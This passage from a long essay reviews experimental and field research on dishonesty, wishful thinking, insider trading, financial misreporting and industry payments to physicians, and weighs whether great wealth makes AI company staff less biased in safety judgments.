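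Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, gives good reasons to be cautious about this literature. He examined 286 test results from 99 of the articles in the meta-analysis and estimated that exact replications of the studies with significant results would reach significance only about 38% of the time. In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one result, the results looked too good to be true. He also noted a series of fraud allegations and retractions in the field. His findings suggest that journals published positive results too readily, though they don't discredit any particular study. They also weaken the negative results on reward size, because small studies can easily miss a real effect.

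*Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the blog Data Colada, objects that the meta-analysis compared tasks that differed in far more than their rules. For example, one paper tested whether people in 16 countries would lie for a chocolate, under three conditions in each country, and the meta-analysis counted it as 48 experiments. This objection applies less to the comparisons of reward size, because each one compares people within the same study.

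### Hoping for high prices

In all these games, the participant knows the truth and decides whether to report it. The more worrying possibility for AI staff is that wanting a result leads them to believe it. *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) tested this with 145 Oxford students, none of them studying business, finance or economics. They saw charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price. About half played farmers, whose payment rose with the price of wheat, and the rest played bakers, whose payment fell with it. Everyone also earned a bonus for accuracy, and predictions could not affect the price, so the best strategy was to predict as accurately as possible. The farmers nevertheless predicted higher prices than the bakers.

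Mayraz then asked whether people are less biased when mistakes cost them more. One theory treats wishful thinking as a bargain, in which people accept some mistakes in exchange for the pleasure of expecting good news. In a simplified version, let s be what a person gains when the price rises by one unit, b the bias in their prediction, and a the size of the penalty for errors. The bias adds s × b in pleasant expectations and costs a × b² in lost bonus. The best bargain is then

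b = s / (2a)

If people choose how biased to be, making the penalty for error five times as large should cut the bias to a fifth. Mayraz raised the maximum bonus for accuracy from £1 to £5 and found no reduction. He preferred a theory in which people do not choose their bias, so it grows with the financial stake (s) but does not depend on the penalty for error (a).

Of these two quantities, the wealth argument concerns s. Getting richer makes a change in the share price matter less, but doesn't change what happens to the world if a safety judgment is wrong. Mayraz collected much less evidence about s than about the other quantity. In two sessions he halved what the students stood to gain or lose from the price, and the estimated bias was about half as large, as the third premise predicts. But he had too little data to rule out that the bias had stayed the same.

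The basic finding is also in doubt. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez tried to replicate it and found apparent pessimism instead. Other laboratory studies of people hoping for gains also had mixed results. Engelmann and colleagues suspected that people deceive themselves more readily when they fear losing something.

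### Fearing shocks and losses

The five experiments had 1,714 participants. In each trial, participants had to say which of two types of pattern they saw. One type was a threat. When it appeared, the participant had a one-in-three chance of receiving a mild electric shock or losing money within eight seconds of answering. The answer did not affect this chance, and correct answers earned a bonus, so participants had nothing to gain from a comforting mistake.

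Participants recognized the threatening patterns less often than the harmless ones. The gap appeared with shocks and with money, in the laboratory and online. It persisted in later trials and was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In the fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the same kind of payment either as a loss or as a gain, and found wishful thinking only when people faced losses.

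The experimenters also varied how much people could lose. Participants reported more anxiety when they could lose more, but larger losses had no statistically significant effect on wishful thinking. Of all the results here, this one bears most directly on the third premise for wishful belief, and it counts against that premise. The experiments could have missed a modest effect, though, so the size of the loss may still matter.

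Someone with $45 million in company shares has a great deal to lose, while a new hire with an unvested grant may still think of the shares as something she could gain. If the laboratory difference between losses and gains carries over to company shares, the richer person would be more prone to wishful thinking, which is the reverse of what the wealth argument predicts. But new hires may count their grants as their own from the first day, in which case they would fear losses too.

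Larger bonuses for accuracy had little effect in the first three experiments, even when they were up to 200 times as large. Participants took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but they were neither more accurate nor less biased. The fourth experiment let participants look at the pattern for as long as they liked, so that effort could give them better information. In that experiment, a higher bonus reduced wishful thinking among the people who worked harder and became more accurate.

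An AI evaluator is more like the participants in the fourth experiment, because she can run more tests. Concern about making a terrible mistake could therefore reduce her bias, as long as she investigates reassuring results as thoroughly as alarming ones. If she investigates only the alarming results, the extra effort could make the bias worse.

### Would staff notice?

The Anthropic employee who replied under Carlsmith's post said they had not noticed equity affecting their arguments inside the company. This is reasonable evidence against deliberate dishonesty for money, since people usually know when they are doing that. It is much weaker evidence against wishful thinking, which people are less likely to notice in themselves.

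Engelmann and colleagues paid participants for correct answers, so participants had good reason to correct any bias they noticed. Most were probably unaware of their bias or unable to correct it. Concentrating harder didn't help them in the first three experiments either. An employee who remembers agonizing over a decision may likewise have tried hard and still be wrong about the result.

Mayraz found that the more confident students were more biased, and so were those who believed that market prices are predictable. He had worried that his students thought prices were impossible to predict and simply wrote down the numbers they wanted, but in that case the least confident students should have been the most biased.

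People tend to see bias more readily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Critics of AI companies are subject to it too, and may notice a researcher's shares but overlook their own reasons for wanting the researcher to be wrong.

Engelmann and colleagues found fairly stable differences in how prone people are to wishful thinking, so the employee may be someone it affects little. The researchers could tell because each participant made many judgments with known answers. A safety evaluator makes far fewer judgments and often never learns whether a reassuring one was right.

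Loyalty is different because people may notice it and approve of it. An employee who gives the company the benefit of the doubt may see that as fairness to colleagues whose good intentions she knows firsthand. Asking her whether she thinks about her shares would not reveal her loyalty.

### A dilemma for the wealth argument

Critics can use these results to argue that wealth doesn't protect AI staff from bias. If bias doesn't depend on the size of the stake, it won't shrink when the money matters less, and if it does depend on size, AI staff should be very biased because they have millions of dollars at stake.

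The second half skips a step. A stake can be huge in dollars but have little value to its holder, as the richer employee's did at γ = 3. A defender of the wealth argument can agree that bias grows with the stake's value to its holder and reply that γ is high. The critic then needs to show either that γ is not high or that bias depends on something else, such as the stake's dollar amount or the fraction of the holder's wealth it makes up.

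Bias could also rise with the stake at first and then level off. Results from the mind game at another person's expense look a little like this, with 29% of players claiming the money at $5 and 49% at both $20 and $50. If wishful belief works the same way, wealth would have to make the stake matter far less to staff before it reduced their bias much.

The first half of the dilemma is sounder, but it may imply that refusing shares removes little bias, which critics may not like. AI staff have many reasons besides their shares to hope that a model is safe. They want the project to succeed and their friends to keep their jobs, and they don't want a dangerous model in the world. If weak hopes bias people about as much as strong ones, these reasons might already produce most of the bias, and shares would add little. That would fit the Anthropic employee's belief that equity accounts for only a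 tiny fraction of their total bias.

But this would not support the wealth argument, because a poor employee's shares would add just as little. Engelmann and colleagues also didn't test whether several reasons for hoping together bias people more than one. They only made a single threat larger. Shares may also favor a particular conclusion. Fear of a dangerous model can lead someone either to deny the danger or to support delaying the release, while shares mostly give them a reason to oppose delay.

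The third premise therefore looks right for calculated gain, doubtful for wishful belief and wrong for loyalty. Wealth would protect AI staff best against calculated gain, but they need that protection least because colleagues have the best chance of catching this kind of bias.

### Laboratory sums and real fortunes

One objection is that these experiments involved tiny sums. The richer employee could lose $9 million, which is 180,000 times the largest payment in Kajackaite and Gneezy's games. Kajackaite and Gneezy wondered what would happen at $500. Mayraz called his stakes relatively trivial and thought much bigger prizes might be prohibitively expensive. A relation that looks flat between $1 and $50 could rise steeply somewhere in the millions, or fall if people with that much at stake become more careful or ask someone else to decide.

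The size of the gap depends on how we compare the sums. For a student with $5,000 in savings, $50 is 1% of her wealth, the same share as the physician's $20,000. At γ = 1, the employee's $9 million loss matters 20 times as much to him as the $50 does to her, but at γ = 1.26 it matters only about twice as much. At γ = 2, the $50 matters about 450 times as much to her as the $9 million does to him.

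That last figure is hard to believe, probably because savings are a poor measure of what a student has. If we add $1 million for her future earnings, the employee's loss matters about 4,000 times as much as the student's $50 at γ = 1, and about 90 times as much at γ = 2. But students may not think about their future earnings during an experiment, and $50 may seem like a lot to them because nothing else is at stake.

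Laboratory experiments also differ from work at an AI company in ways unrelated to the amount of money. Gerlach and colleagues found less dishonesty in field experiments than in laboratory ones. A professional who lies risks her career, and colleagues may check her work. But a safety evaluator has months to find reasons for the conclusion she prefers, while participants in these experiments quickly judged a pattern or a chart.

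Neither half of the dilemma is proven for fortunes of millions. But the objection that the experiments used tiny sums mainly weakens the claim that huge stakes produce huge bias, because researchers would need to study huge stakes to show that. Small sums are what they need to show that bias can survive when little money is at stake. Engelmann and colleagues' participants misread patterns because of losses that would not have changed their lives, which is a reason to doubt that an employee becomes impartial once a loss would no longer change his life.

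## Do large fortunes steady the judgment of executives and bankers?

Company executives have far more money at stake than any laboratory could offer, and researchers can often look up what those executives own. Because researchers can't assign fortunes at random, studies of executives are weaker than experiments at showing causes, but they are much better at showing how people behave when real fortunes are involved.

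Most research on executives and bankers concerns conduct, such as selling shares before bad news or misstating profits. People usually know when they do these things, so this research mainly tests for deliberate profit-seeking. Fewer studies examine what executives and bankers sincerely believed.

### Selling before the price falls

A company's directors and senior managers, known as insiders, usually learn of problems before the public does. The law forbids them to trade on important secrets, but much of what they know is too vague or minor to fall under this ban. A manager who senses that orders are slowing can often sell some shares with little legal risk, though investors and journalists may criticize her for it if the price then drops.

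Kallunki and three co-authors (2018), in *Do an Insider's Wealth and Income Matter in the Decision to Engage...*, tested whether richer insiders do less insider trading. They linked the reported trades of insiders at Swedish listed companies to records of their wealth and income, and sorted the insiders into low, middle and high categories. Compared with people in the low category, those in the middle category had on average 26 times as much wealth, and those in the high category had 46 times as much.

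In the month after an insider in the low wealth category sold shares, the price fell by an average of 1.70% relative to the market, with a median fall of 2.44%. These insiders also sold more when the coming fall was larger. After sales by wealthier insiders, neither the average nor the median return was significantly negative. The difference remained after accounting for other reasons to sell, such as taxes, a need for cash or a wish to diversify.

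This favors the wealth argument, but rich insiders also bought shares before the price rose, just as less rich insiders did. If the rich ones no longer cared about extra money, they would have had little reason to time their purchases so well. Kallunki pointed to earlier research suggesting that a well-timed sale carries more legal and reputational risk for an insider than a well-timed purchase. A rich insider may decide that the money from a purchase is worth the risk but the money from a sale isn't. If so, rich people still want more money but are less willing to risk their reputations for it.

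The sums involved were probably small. An insider who sold $100,000 of shares before an average fall would have avoided losing $1,700. Cziraki and Gider (2017), in *Perks or Peanuts?*, estimated that the median insider in their sample made an abnormal profit of only $464 a year from legal insider trading. At γ = 1.26, a fixed gain would matter about 125 times as much to someone in Kallunki's low category as to someone with 46 times the wealth, so we should expect the richer person to lose interest first. The finding supports the premise that a given sum matters less to the rich, but it provides little evidence about sums that grow with the fortune.

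Other research on Swedish insiders comes closer to that question. Kallunki, Nilsson and Hellström (2009), in *Why do insiders trade?*, found that insiders sold more before bad earnings news when shares in their own company made up a larger part of their wealth. In a summary of the work, they explained that they could measure that proportion directly because their data also covered insiders' other shares and remaining wealth.

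Their result fits the earlier calculation, in which concentration mattered at least as much as the size of the fortune. But someone with nearly everything in one company also has the best innocent reason to sell, which is to diversify. Kallunki, Nilsson and Hellström concluded that rebalancing, taxes and behavioral biases mattered most in insiders' decisions to trade.

*Corporate insiders' personal characteristics and insider trading*, a dissertation, examines trading in closed windows, when insiders are supposed to stay out of the market. Less wealthy insiders earned significantly larger returns than others on shares they sold in those periods, and their sales predicted disappointing earnings. This extends the Swedish result to bolder behavior but does not independently confirm it, because the dissertation includes the 2018 research.

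### Rich executives charged with crimes

Criminal cases in the United States suggest the opposite. In *Do They Do It for the Money?*, Bhattacharya and Marshall (2011) collected data on all top executives indicted for illegal insider trades made between 1989 and 2002. They started from the economic theory that people commit a crime when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Under this theory, poorer executives should commit more of these crimes, because an extra dollar means more to them and they have less future pay to lose.

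Indictments were concentrated among the richer executives, even after Bhattacharya and Marshall accounted for the executive's age and the company's size, industry and growth prospects. Richer executives may simply have had better opportunities, so the researchers also looked at executives who traded on news of a coming merger. For these trades, they could measure the temptation by how much the share price rose in the 30 days before the announcement. Richer executives still committed more of the illegal trading.

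Regulators accused the businesswoman Martha Stewart of avoiding a loss of $45,673 in 2001, when she was worth about $650 million. At γ = 1, that sum would have mattered less than a hundredth as much to her as the $20,000 payment does to the physician in the earlier example.

The main weakness is that indictments cover only people whom prosecutors caught and chose to charge. Prosecutors may prefer rich defendants because their cases attract attention. Bhattacharya and Marshall tried to remove this effect statistically, and the result did not change, but no such correction can account for people who were never caught.

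The American and Swedish findings can both be right. In Kallunki's model, more wealth makes insiders less willing to use private information as long as the legal risk is low. When the penalties include heavy fines and prison, someone who ignores them may not be calculating carefully at all. Bhattacharya and Marshall suggested hubris or company culture as possible motives, though their data could not test either. A prosecutor in the case against Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had told them that executives trade illegally because they think they can get away with it. If he was right, a fortune might make the problem worse by making its owner feel untouchable.

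### When advisers lose money on their homes

Rich people differ from poorer people in many ways besides wealth, so following the same people as their wealth changes is more informative than comparing the two groups.

Dimmock, Gerken and van Alfen (2021), in *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct*, used financial advisers' home addresses to track changes in the value of their homes. They compared each adviser with others who worked at the same firm and lived in the same ZIP code. These advisers share an employer and a local economy, but one person's home may lose value while another's keeps its value.

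*Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* found that advisers committed more misconduct when their homes did worse. An adviser's housing losses also predicted misconduct against customers in other states, whose homes were in different markets, so quicker complaints from customers who had lost money on their own homes probably don't fully explain the pattern. The effect was stronger among advisers whose careers were less at risk if they misbehaved, as we would expect if they were weighing gains against risks. An earlier version of the paper attributed part of the increase to willful acts such as churning, which means trading too often in a client's account, typically to earn commissions.

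This is better causal evidence for the wealth argument than the comparison of Swedish insiders, because it follows changes in the same people. But it concerns losses to people who may have little besides a mortgaged home. An adviser whose home loses a third of its value may be unable to move or refinance, and may fear bankruptcy. An AI employee who goes from $5 million to $50 million escapes no comparable trouble, since she was already secure. The research therefore supports the claim that financial trouble makes people less honest, but gives much weaker support to the claim that great riches make comfortable people more honest.

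It also suggests when the protection might fail. Suppose an employee has $10 million in company shares that she can't yet sell, and has taken on a large mortgage expecting to sell them soon. If the share price halves, she is still a millionaire, but she may be short of cash and frightened. She is then more like an adviser whose home has lost value than a rich insider in Sweden, and a worrying safety result would be especially unwelcome to her.

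### Why richer chief executives get larger stakes

Employers may also undo the effect of wealth by giving richer people more to gain or lose. Becker (2006), in *Wealth and Executive Compensation*, found that richer chief executives in Sweden received stronger incentives. He excluded shares in their own company from their wealth, so the result is not just that executives with more shares are both richer and more exposed to the share price.

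His explanation was that rich people mind a given risk less. Under the standard utility formula, a person's absolute risk aversion, which measures how much they dislike risking a given number of dollars, is γ/W. To avoid a coin flip that would win or lose them s dollars, they would pay approximately

½ × (γ/W) × s²

as long as s is small compared with their wealth. At γ = 1.26, avoiding a coin flip for $100,000 is worth about $3,150 to someone with $2 million, but only about $126 to someone with $50 million. A company can therefore expose the richer person to much larger swings without having to pay her much extra for the risk.

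Wealth might instead reflect power, if rich executives can demand the contracts they like. Becker tested this with executives' wealth from earlier years, typically before the company hired them, and the result held for only one of his two measures of incentives. The result was no stronger where owners probably had less oversight, and richer executives were not paid more overall. Both findings count against power, and the second also counts against the idea that richer executives were more skilled.

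Becker studied how boards set pay, not how well executives judge. But his finding shows why we can't assume that a rich executive has the same stake as a less wealthy one and cares less about it. Early AI employees who have kept their shares also have both a fortune and a large stake, though nobody planned it.

### Shares, options and misstated accounts

There is little evidence that the executives who own the most equity are the most careful with their company's accounts, as we might expect them to be if large holdings steadied judgment. Researchers disagree, however, about which feature of equity is harmful.

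*Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?* (Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson, 2007) examined the wave of corrected accounts that followed the stock market bubble of the late 1990s. It found that a company was much more likely to have misstated its accounts if its chief executive had very large holdings of in-the-money options, which let the holder buy shares for less than the market price. Misstatements were also more likely if the company was raising new money, was constrained by certain loan conditions, or had a chief executive who also chaired the board.

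*The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013) argues that executives do not necessarily lie more when more of their wealth depends on the share price. False accounts can raise the price for a while, but they also add risk, because the price usually collapses if someone discovers the truth. Executives with a lot of equity would gain more from the rise and lose more from the collapse. If they dislike risk, the possible gain encourages them to misreport while the added risk discourages them.

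An option can change this by protecting its holder from losses. Suppose a share costs $100, and a risky decision is equally likely to raise the price to $150 or cut it to $50. Someone with an option to buy at $1 could make $99 today, or either $149 or $49 after the decision. The average is still $99, so the decision adds risk but no expected gain. Someone with an option to buy at $100 would make nothing today, and either $50 or nothing after the decision. The average is $25, so he gains from the risk itself.

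Armstrong and colleagues measured these two features separately for the five highest-paid executives at 2,446 US companies between 1992 and 2009, a total of 20,445 company-years. The first feature, called delta, is the number of dollars an executive's equity gains when the share price rises by 1%. The second, called vega, is the number of dollars it gains when the price becomes slightly more volatile. They then looked for three signs of misreporting:

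- corrections to the accounts that involved fraud, misrepresentation or an official investigation
- enforcement releases from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator
- unusually large discretionary accruals, the parts of reported profit that depend on managers' estimates and that a statistical model cannot explain

The table compares companies in the lowest and highest tenths for vega, after accounting for company size, performance and other factors.

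| Sign of misreporting | Average across all company-years | Increase from lowest to highest tenth for vega |
|---|---|---|
| Serious correction to the accounts | 3% of company-years | 3 percentage points |
| SEC enforcement release | 2% of company-years | 2 percentage points |
| Discretionary accruals, by one common model | 12.2% of company assets | 4.9% of company assets |

These effects are large compared with the averages, although two other models of accruals gave increases of less than 2% of assets. Delta also predicted misreporting when Armstrong and colleagues considered it alone, but in nearly all their tests the relation disappeared once they controlled for vega. Vega still predicted misreporting when they compared each company with itself across years, so a lasting feature of the company is less likely to explain the result.

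This doesn't fully explain what Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson found. An option that is far in the money behaves almost like a share, so it has a low vega and gives its holder little reason to take risks. If only the reward for risk mattered, large holdings of such options should not make misstatements more likely. In further tests, Armstrong and colleagues found that the value of executives' in-the-money options and the share of their pay that came as equity both helped predict misreporting, even after accounting for delta and vega. The fraction of the company that executives owned did not. The amount of equity may therefore matter as well as its reward for risk, depending on how we measure the amount.

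Neither team measured what executives owned outside their company. An executive with $10 million in options and nothing else looks the same in these data as one who also has $100 million in government bonds, though they should behave differently if wealth steadies judgment. The data also omit undetected misreporting. They can show that large holdings in their own company don't reliably keep executives honest, but not whether other wealth helps.

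The dispute matters for AI staff because their equity takes different forms. An early Anthropic employee whose options let her buy shares for 52 cents is like the person with the $1 option. She gains nothing from risk itself, and a scandal could cost her a fortune. Armstrong and colleagues cite earlier research which found that SEC enforcement cost companies an average of 38% of their market value. If hiding a dangerous flaw in a model could lead to a loss like that, her shares give her a reason to find the flaw early.

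Owning shares can give a person a reason to prevent dangers that would lower their value, and defenders of staff equity could make more of this argument than they usually do. However, it works only for dangers that she expects to come to light while she still holds the shares, because if she can sell first, someone else bears the loss. She also has to recognize the danger as real, and wishful thinking may prevent that.

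### Misstatements that begin with optimism

Even false accounts often begin without a plan to deceive. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, read the SEC's enforcement releases on 49 companies from 1996 to 2003. They judged that the releases described fraud in 13 cases. The main motive in those cases was personal gain, and the SEC made at least one executive give up money. In the other 36, executives had mostly been trying to meet profit targets or support the share price before raising money, and the first misstatement reflected optimism that was not necessarily intentional.

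Suppose a company has $100 million in sales every year. In the first year its managers optimistically count $10 million of the next year's sales and report $110 million. That leaves only $90 million for the second year, so to report $110 million again they must count $20 million of the third year's sales. In the third year they must count $30 million of the fourth year's. The first step could be an honest mistake about how quickly customers would pay, but by the third year the managers know they are overstating sales.

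To test whether these companies were just unluckier than others, rather than more optimistic, Schrand and Zechman compared them with companies of similar size in the same industries. After the first misstatement, true earnings changed in much the same way in both groups, which suggests that the misreporting companies had expected too much. The misreporting companies were also hiring new employees while their performance was declining, which is hard to explain if their managers privately expected failure.

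Executives in the 36 optimism cases had less performance-based pay than executives at the comparison companies, so they made their mistakes despite weaker financial incentives. Executives in the 13 fraud cases had more of both performance-based and fixed pay than those in the 36. On this evidence, high pay was associated more with deliberate deception than with sincere optimism.

That would be a problem for both sides of the argument about AI staff. Wealth could at best protect against the kind of wrongdoing in the 13 cases. It would do little about the 36, and refusing equity might not do much about them either.

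The sample is too small to give this much weight. Schrand and Zechman also had to infer intentions from the regulator's account, so an executive who lied carefully could look merely optimistic. They acknowledged that some of the first misstatements were deliberate but minor. They theorize that overconfident executives are more prone to optimistic misstatements, and two larger samples supported this. The evidence from the original 49 cases was mixed, since indicators of overconfidence such as education and gender did not generally distinguish the misreporting executives from the others.

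Optimism may also affect how financial advisers behave. McLean, Wang and Zhao found that advisers in places with high optimism about local stocks were 23% more likely than advisers elsewhere to be involved in a misconduct case the following year. Local companies then tended to announce disappointing earnings. Some advisers may have exploited hopeful customers, while others may have shared their optimism and sold bad investments in good faith. Customers who lose money are also more likely to file complaints, so the number of cases can rise even if advisers behave no differently.

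### Bankers before the 2008 crisis

The 2008 financial crisis also helps separate belief from deceit, because executives who secretly expected a crash could have protected their own money. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that chief executives of US banks did not reduce their holdings of bank shares before the crisis and lost very large sums, so their large personal stakes evidently did not make them see the danger. Banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and some evidence suggests they did worse.

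*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) found that from 2000 to 2008, the top five executives took out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and about $1 billion at Lehman Brothers, through cash bonuses and sales of shares. Both investment banks failed in 2008, and the paper disputed the common belief that their executives had lost everything. People who have already put away that much can afford to gamble with the shares they still hold. The executives' losses are therefore weaker evidence of sincere belief in their banks than they first appear, though two failed banks may not represent the industry.

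Neither work isolates the effect of wealth by comparing rich bankers with poorer ones. But the Bear Stearns and Lehman executives had fortunes safely outside their companies, as the wealth argument requires, and their banks still took ruinous risks. Such a fortune can free someone to ignore a danger as well as to report it.

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the home purchases of 400 mid-level managers who worked with securitized mortgages, which are home loans that banks bundle together and sell to investors. It compared them with lawyers and stock analysts who did not specialize in property. Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold their homes or put off buying. On average, the managers did neither, and some groups bought more housing while prices were near their peak.

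A home is also a place to live, so someone might buy one despite expecting its price to fall. Even so, the result suggests that most of these managers believed in the market they helped to create. It doesn't show that their pay caused this belief. People already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to choose the work, just as people optimistic about AI may be more likely to join AI companies.

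### How far AI staff resemble executives

Senior executives have far more power over their company's share price than most AI researchers do. A finance chief can change reported profits directly, and the market may react the same day, whereas a single researcher's recommendation rarely moves the price much. The findings on misstated accounts therefore apply best to founders, senior leaders and the few people who can block a release. For other staff, they probably overstate the risk that someone will deliberately skew a decision for financial gain.

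Wishful belief depends less on having power over the price. The mid-level managers in securitized finance could not hold up the housing market on their own, yet many of them still seem to have trusted it. They resemble ordinary AI staff more closely than the chief executives do, because they were well-paid specialists in a booming industry whose colleagues were making the same bet.

False accounts are also easier to detect than many wrong safety judgments, because the cash eventually fails to arrive. Regulators and auditors can then identify misstatements years later, and researchers can count them. If an evaluator wrongly decides that a model is safe, there may be no accident for a long time, or an accident may have several possible causes. The absence of similar scandals among AI staff is weak evidence that they are unbiased, since nobody has a comparable record to search.

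Schrand and Zechman's cases suggest what a sincere misjudgment might look like at an AI company. An evaluator gets an alarming result, decides that the test was faulty, and approves the model. The next model gives the same result. If she now takes it seriously, she must explain why she dismissed it before, and the company may already have promised the new model to customers. Her first decision may have been an honest mistake unrelated to her shares. By the second, she also has her reputation to protect, and being wealthy does not remove that reason to call the test faulty again.

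## Do high-earning physicians respond less to money?

Public records make it unusually easy to study how money affects physicians' decisions. Since 2013, drug and device companies in the United States have had to report what they give to doctors, including single meals. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and people with disabilities, publishes what each doctor prescribes to its patients. Researchers can therefore study the everyday decisions of hundreds of thousands of doctors, whereas research on executives often relies on the few whom regulators caught.

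If wealth saturation protects judgment, doctors with high incomes should respond weakly to money, and a cheap gift should hardly affect them at all.

### How rich physicians are

Gottlieb, Polyakova and colleagues, in *The Earnings and Labor Supply of U.S. Physicians*, linked federal tax returns to the national registry of physicians. In 2017 the average physician earned $350,000 and the median physician $265,000. About 24% of physicians lived in households in the top 1% of the national income distribution, ranging from 16% of primary care doctors to 57% of surgeons. *International Comparison of Physician Incomes* (Buehler, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians also cluster near the top of the income distribution in Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands, though less than in the United States.

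These figures are incomes, while most of the AI figures given earlier are wealth. American doctors earn only about $60,000 a year in their late twenties, while they are still training, and their average earnings peak at about $425,000 around age 50. Someone who saved $70,000 a year for 30 years would have $2.1 million before investment returns, close to the $2 million held by the physician in the earlier example. A typical doctor is therefore much less wealthy than an early AI employee with $50 million or the recent hire with $5.5 million, although most of the recent hire's grant may not have vested.

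The richest doctors come closer to owning equity. Among physicians aged 40 to 55, the top 1% averaged about $4 million a year, and 80% of them reported at least $25,000 of business income, compared with 35% of all physicians that age. This income often includes a share of a medical practice's profits, which is the nearest thing many doctors have to equity.

### Meals worth less than $20

Meals make up roughly 80% of the payments that companies report, by number, not value. In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues asked whether doctors who accepted a meal from a company prescribed more of the drug it was promoting. Their data covered 279,669 physicians and 63,524 payments related to four brand-name drugs, according to *Pharmaceutical company-sponsored meals associated with higher prescription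 rates* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The table shows the results for doctors who accepted a single meal, reported in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs*. An odds ratio of 1 means they prescribed the promoted drug as often as doctors who accepted no meal. The last column converts each ratio to a rate, assuming that doctors who accepted no meal chose the promoted drug for 5 in every 100 patients who needed a drug of that type.

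| Promoted drug | Alternatives | Odds ratio | Rate after one meal, if the rate without a meal is 5 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | Other statins, which lower cholesterol | 1.18 | about 6 in 100 |
| Olmesartan | Similar blood pressure drugs | 1.52 | about 7 in 100 |
| Nebivolol | Other beta-blockers, for the heart and blood pressure | 1.70 | about 8 in 100 |
| Desvenlafaxine | Similar antidepressants | 2.18 | about 10 in 100 |

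The average meal cost less than $20 (Fortune, 2016). A doctor with the median income who works 50 hours a week earns that much in about 11 minutes. Doctors who accepted more meals or more expensive ones prescribed at even higher rates.

However, sales representatives do not choose doctors at random. They have good reason to visit doctors who treat many suitable patients or already like the drug, and doctors who like the drug may be more willing to have lunch with them. Either could produce the pattern in the table even if the meals had no effect on prescribing. DeJong and colleagues could not rule this out, and they warned that the association they found might not be cause and effect. Healio (2016) also noted that the meals in their data took place between August and December 2013, while the prescriptions came from the whole year, so doctors wrote some of the prescriptions before the meals.

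In *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*, Huang, Li and Basu found direct evidence that payments can follow prescribing. Some doctors were already prescribing increasing amounts of a drug before its maker first paid them.

### Comparing similar doctors

Newham and Valente (2022), in *The Cost of Influence*, tried to separate the effect of payments on prescribing from companies' choice of which doctors to pay. They studied 1,720 physicians in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont who prescribed diabetes drugs between 2014 and 2017. First they estimated each doctor's likelihood of receiving a payment from her patients, past prescribing and location. They dropped doctors in Maine and New Hampshire who had no close match in the other group. Then they used a causal forest, a machine learning method that sorts doctors into small groups with similar characteristics and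 compares prescribing within each group. They also allowed for lasting differences between individual doctors.

The median doctor who received any payments got three a year, worth $30 in total (the mean total was about $66). Nearly all payments were meals or other gifts in kind. Newham and Valente estimated that each $10 still led to 0.8 more prescriptions for brand-name drugs, and that the average payment raised a doctor's brand prescriptions by 4.8%. They cite similar studies that found increases of 5% for blood thinners (Agha and Zeltzer) and 1.6% for a wider range of drugs (Carey and colleagues).

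*The cost of influence* (2024) estimates that each dollar physicians received from a company added $23 to the cost of drugs. An earlier draft put the figure at about $30.

An increase of about 5% is much smaller than the gaps that DeJong and colleagues reported, as we would expect if companies mostly visit doctors who already favor their drugs. The two results measure different things, so we can't say how much of the gap such targeting explains. The later estimate also assumes that sales representatives couldn't foresee a change in a doctor's prescribing from signs that no database recorded. If they could, the estimate would attribute to the payment a change that was coming anyway. Newham and Valente tested how strong such hidden influences would have to be to overturn the result, and judged that they were unlikely to do so.

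Doctors' responses varied, with estimated increases from 2% to 11%. The best predictor of a strong response was having many patients who qualified for a subsidy that covers most of their drug costs. Doctors may feel freer to choose an expensive drug when the patient pays little of the cost. People in the deception games described earlier likewise lied less when a lie would cost the other player more.

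Newham and Valente found no relationship between a doctor's response per dollar and the total value of what she received. If the response per dollar is constant, a doctor who gets twice as much changes her prescribing about twice as much. Their result therefore gives no sign that each dollar has less effect as payments increase, at least up to about $520, the largest yearly total in the data.

### Payments to heart specialists and surgeons

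Specialists earn more than primary care doctors and can receive much larger payments. In 2020, Amarnath Annapureddy and colleagues studied nearly 150,000 patients and the four leading manufacturers of implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart back into a normal rhythm. Of the 4,435 physicians who implanted the devices, 94% had accepted something from a manufacturer, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Heart doctors more likely to implant devices from manufacturers that pay them*.

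Patients were more likely to receive a device from the company that had paid their physician the most. Each company's share of the patients whose physicians it had paid the most was 14.5 to 30.6 percentage points above the expected level. The payments were modest for most of the physicians. The median was $1,211, about 0.3% of an average doctor's yearly income, and only 4% received more than $25,000.

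This was a comparison at one point in time, so it has the same weakness as the research on meals. A physician may have used one company's defibrillators for years and prefer them because she knows them well, which would give the company good reason to pay her to teach others. Annapureddy and colleagues also found no difference in complications in the hospital, and physicians who accepted payments were more likely to implant a more advanced device in patients who needed one, as Medical Xpress' *Manufacturer payments may influence device selection* (2020) reported. Some contact with companies may therefore have helped patients.

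More recently, *Receipt of Industry Payments and Surgeons’ Adoption of Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (Loh, Norton and colleagues, 2026) followed 20,313 surgeons over time, some of whom received payments from Intuitive Surgical, which had nearly the whole market for surgical robots. Among surgeons who received a payment, the share of operations done with a robot rose from 0.8% before the first payment to 11.6% after it. Among comparable surgeons who never received one, it rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The first increase was 9.9 percentage points larger. The two groups had similar trends beforehand, which makes it less likely that the company simply picked surgeons whose use of robots was already growing.

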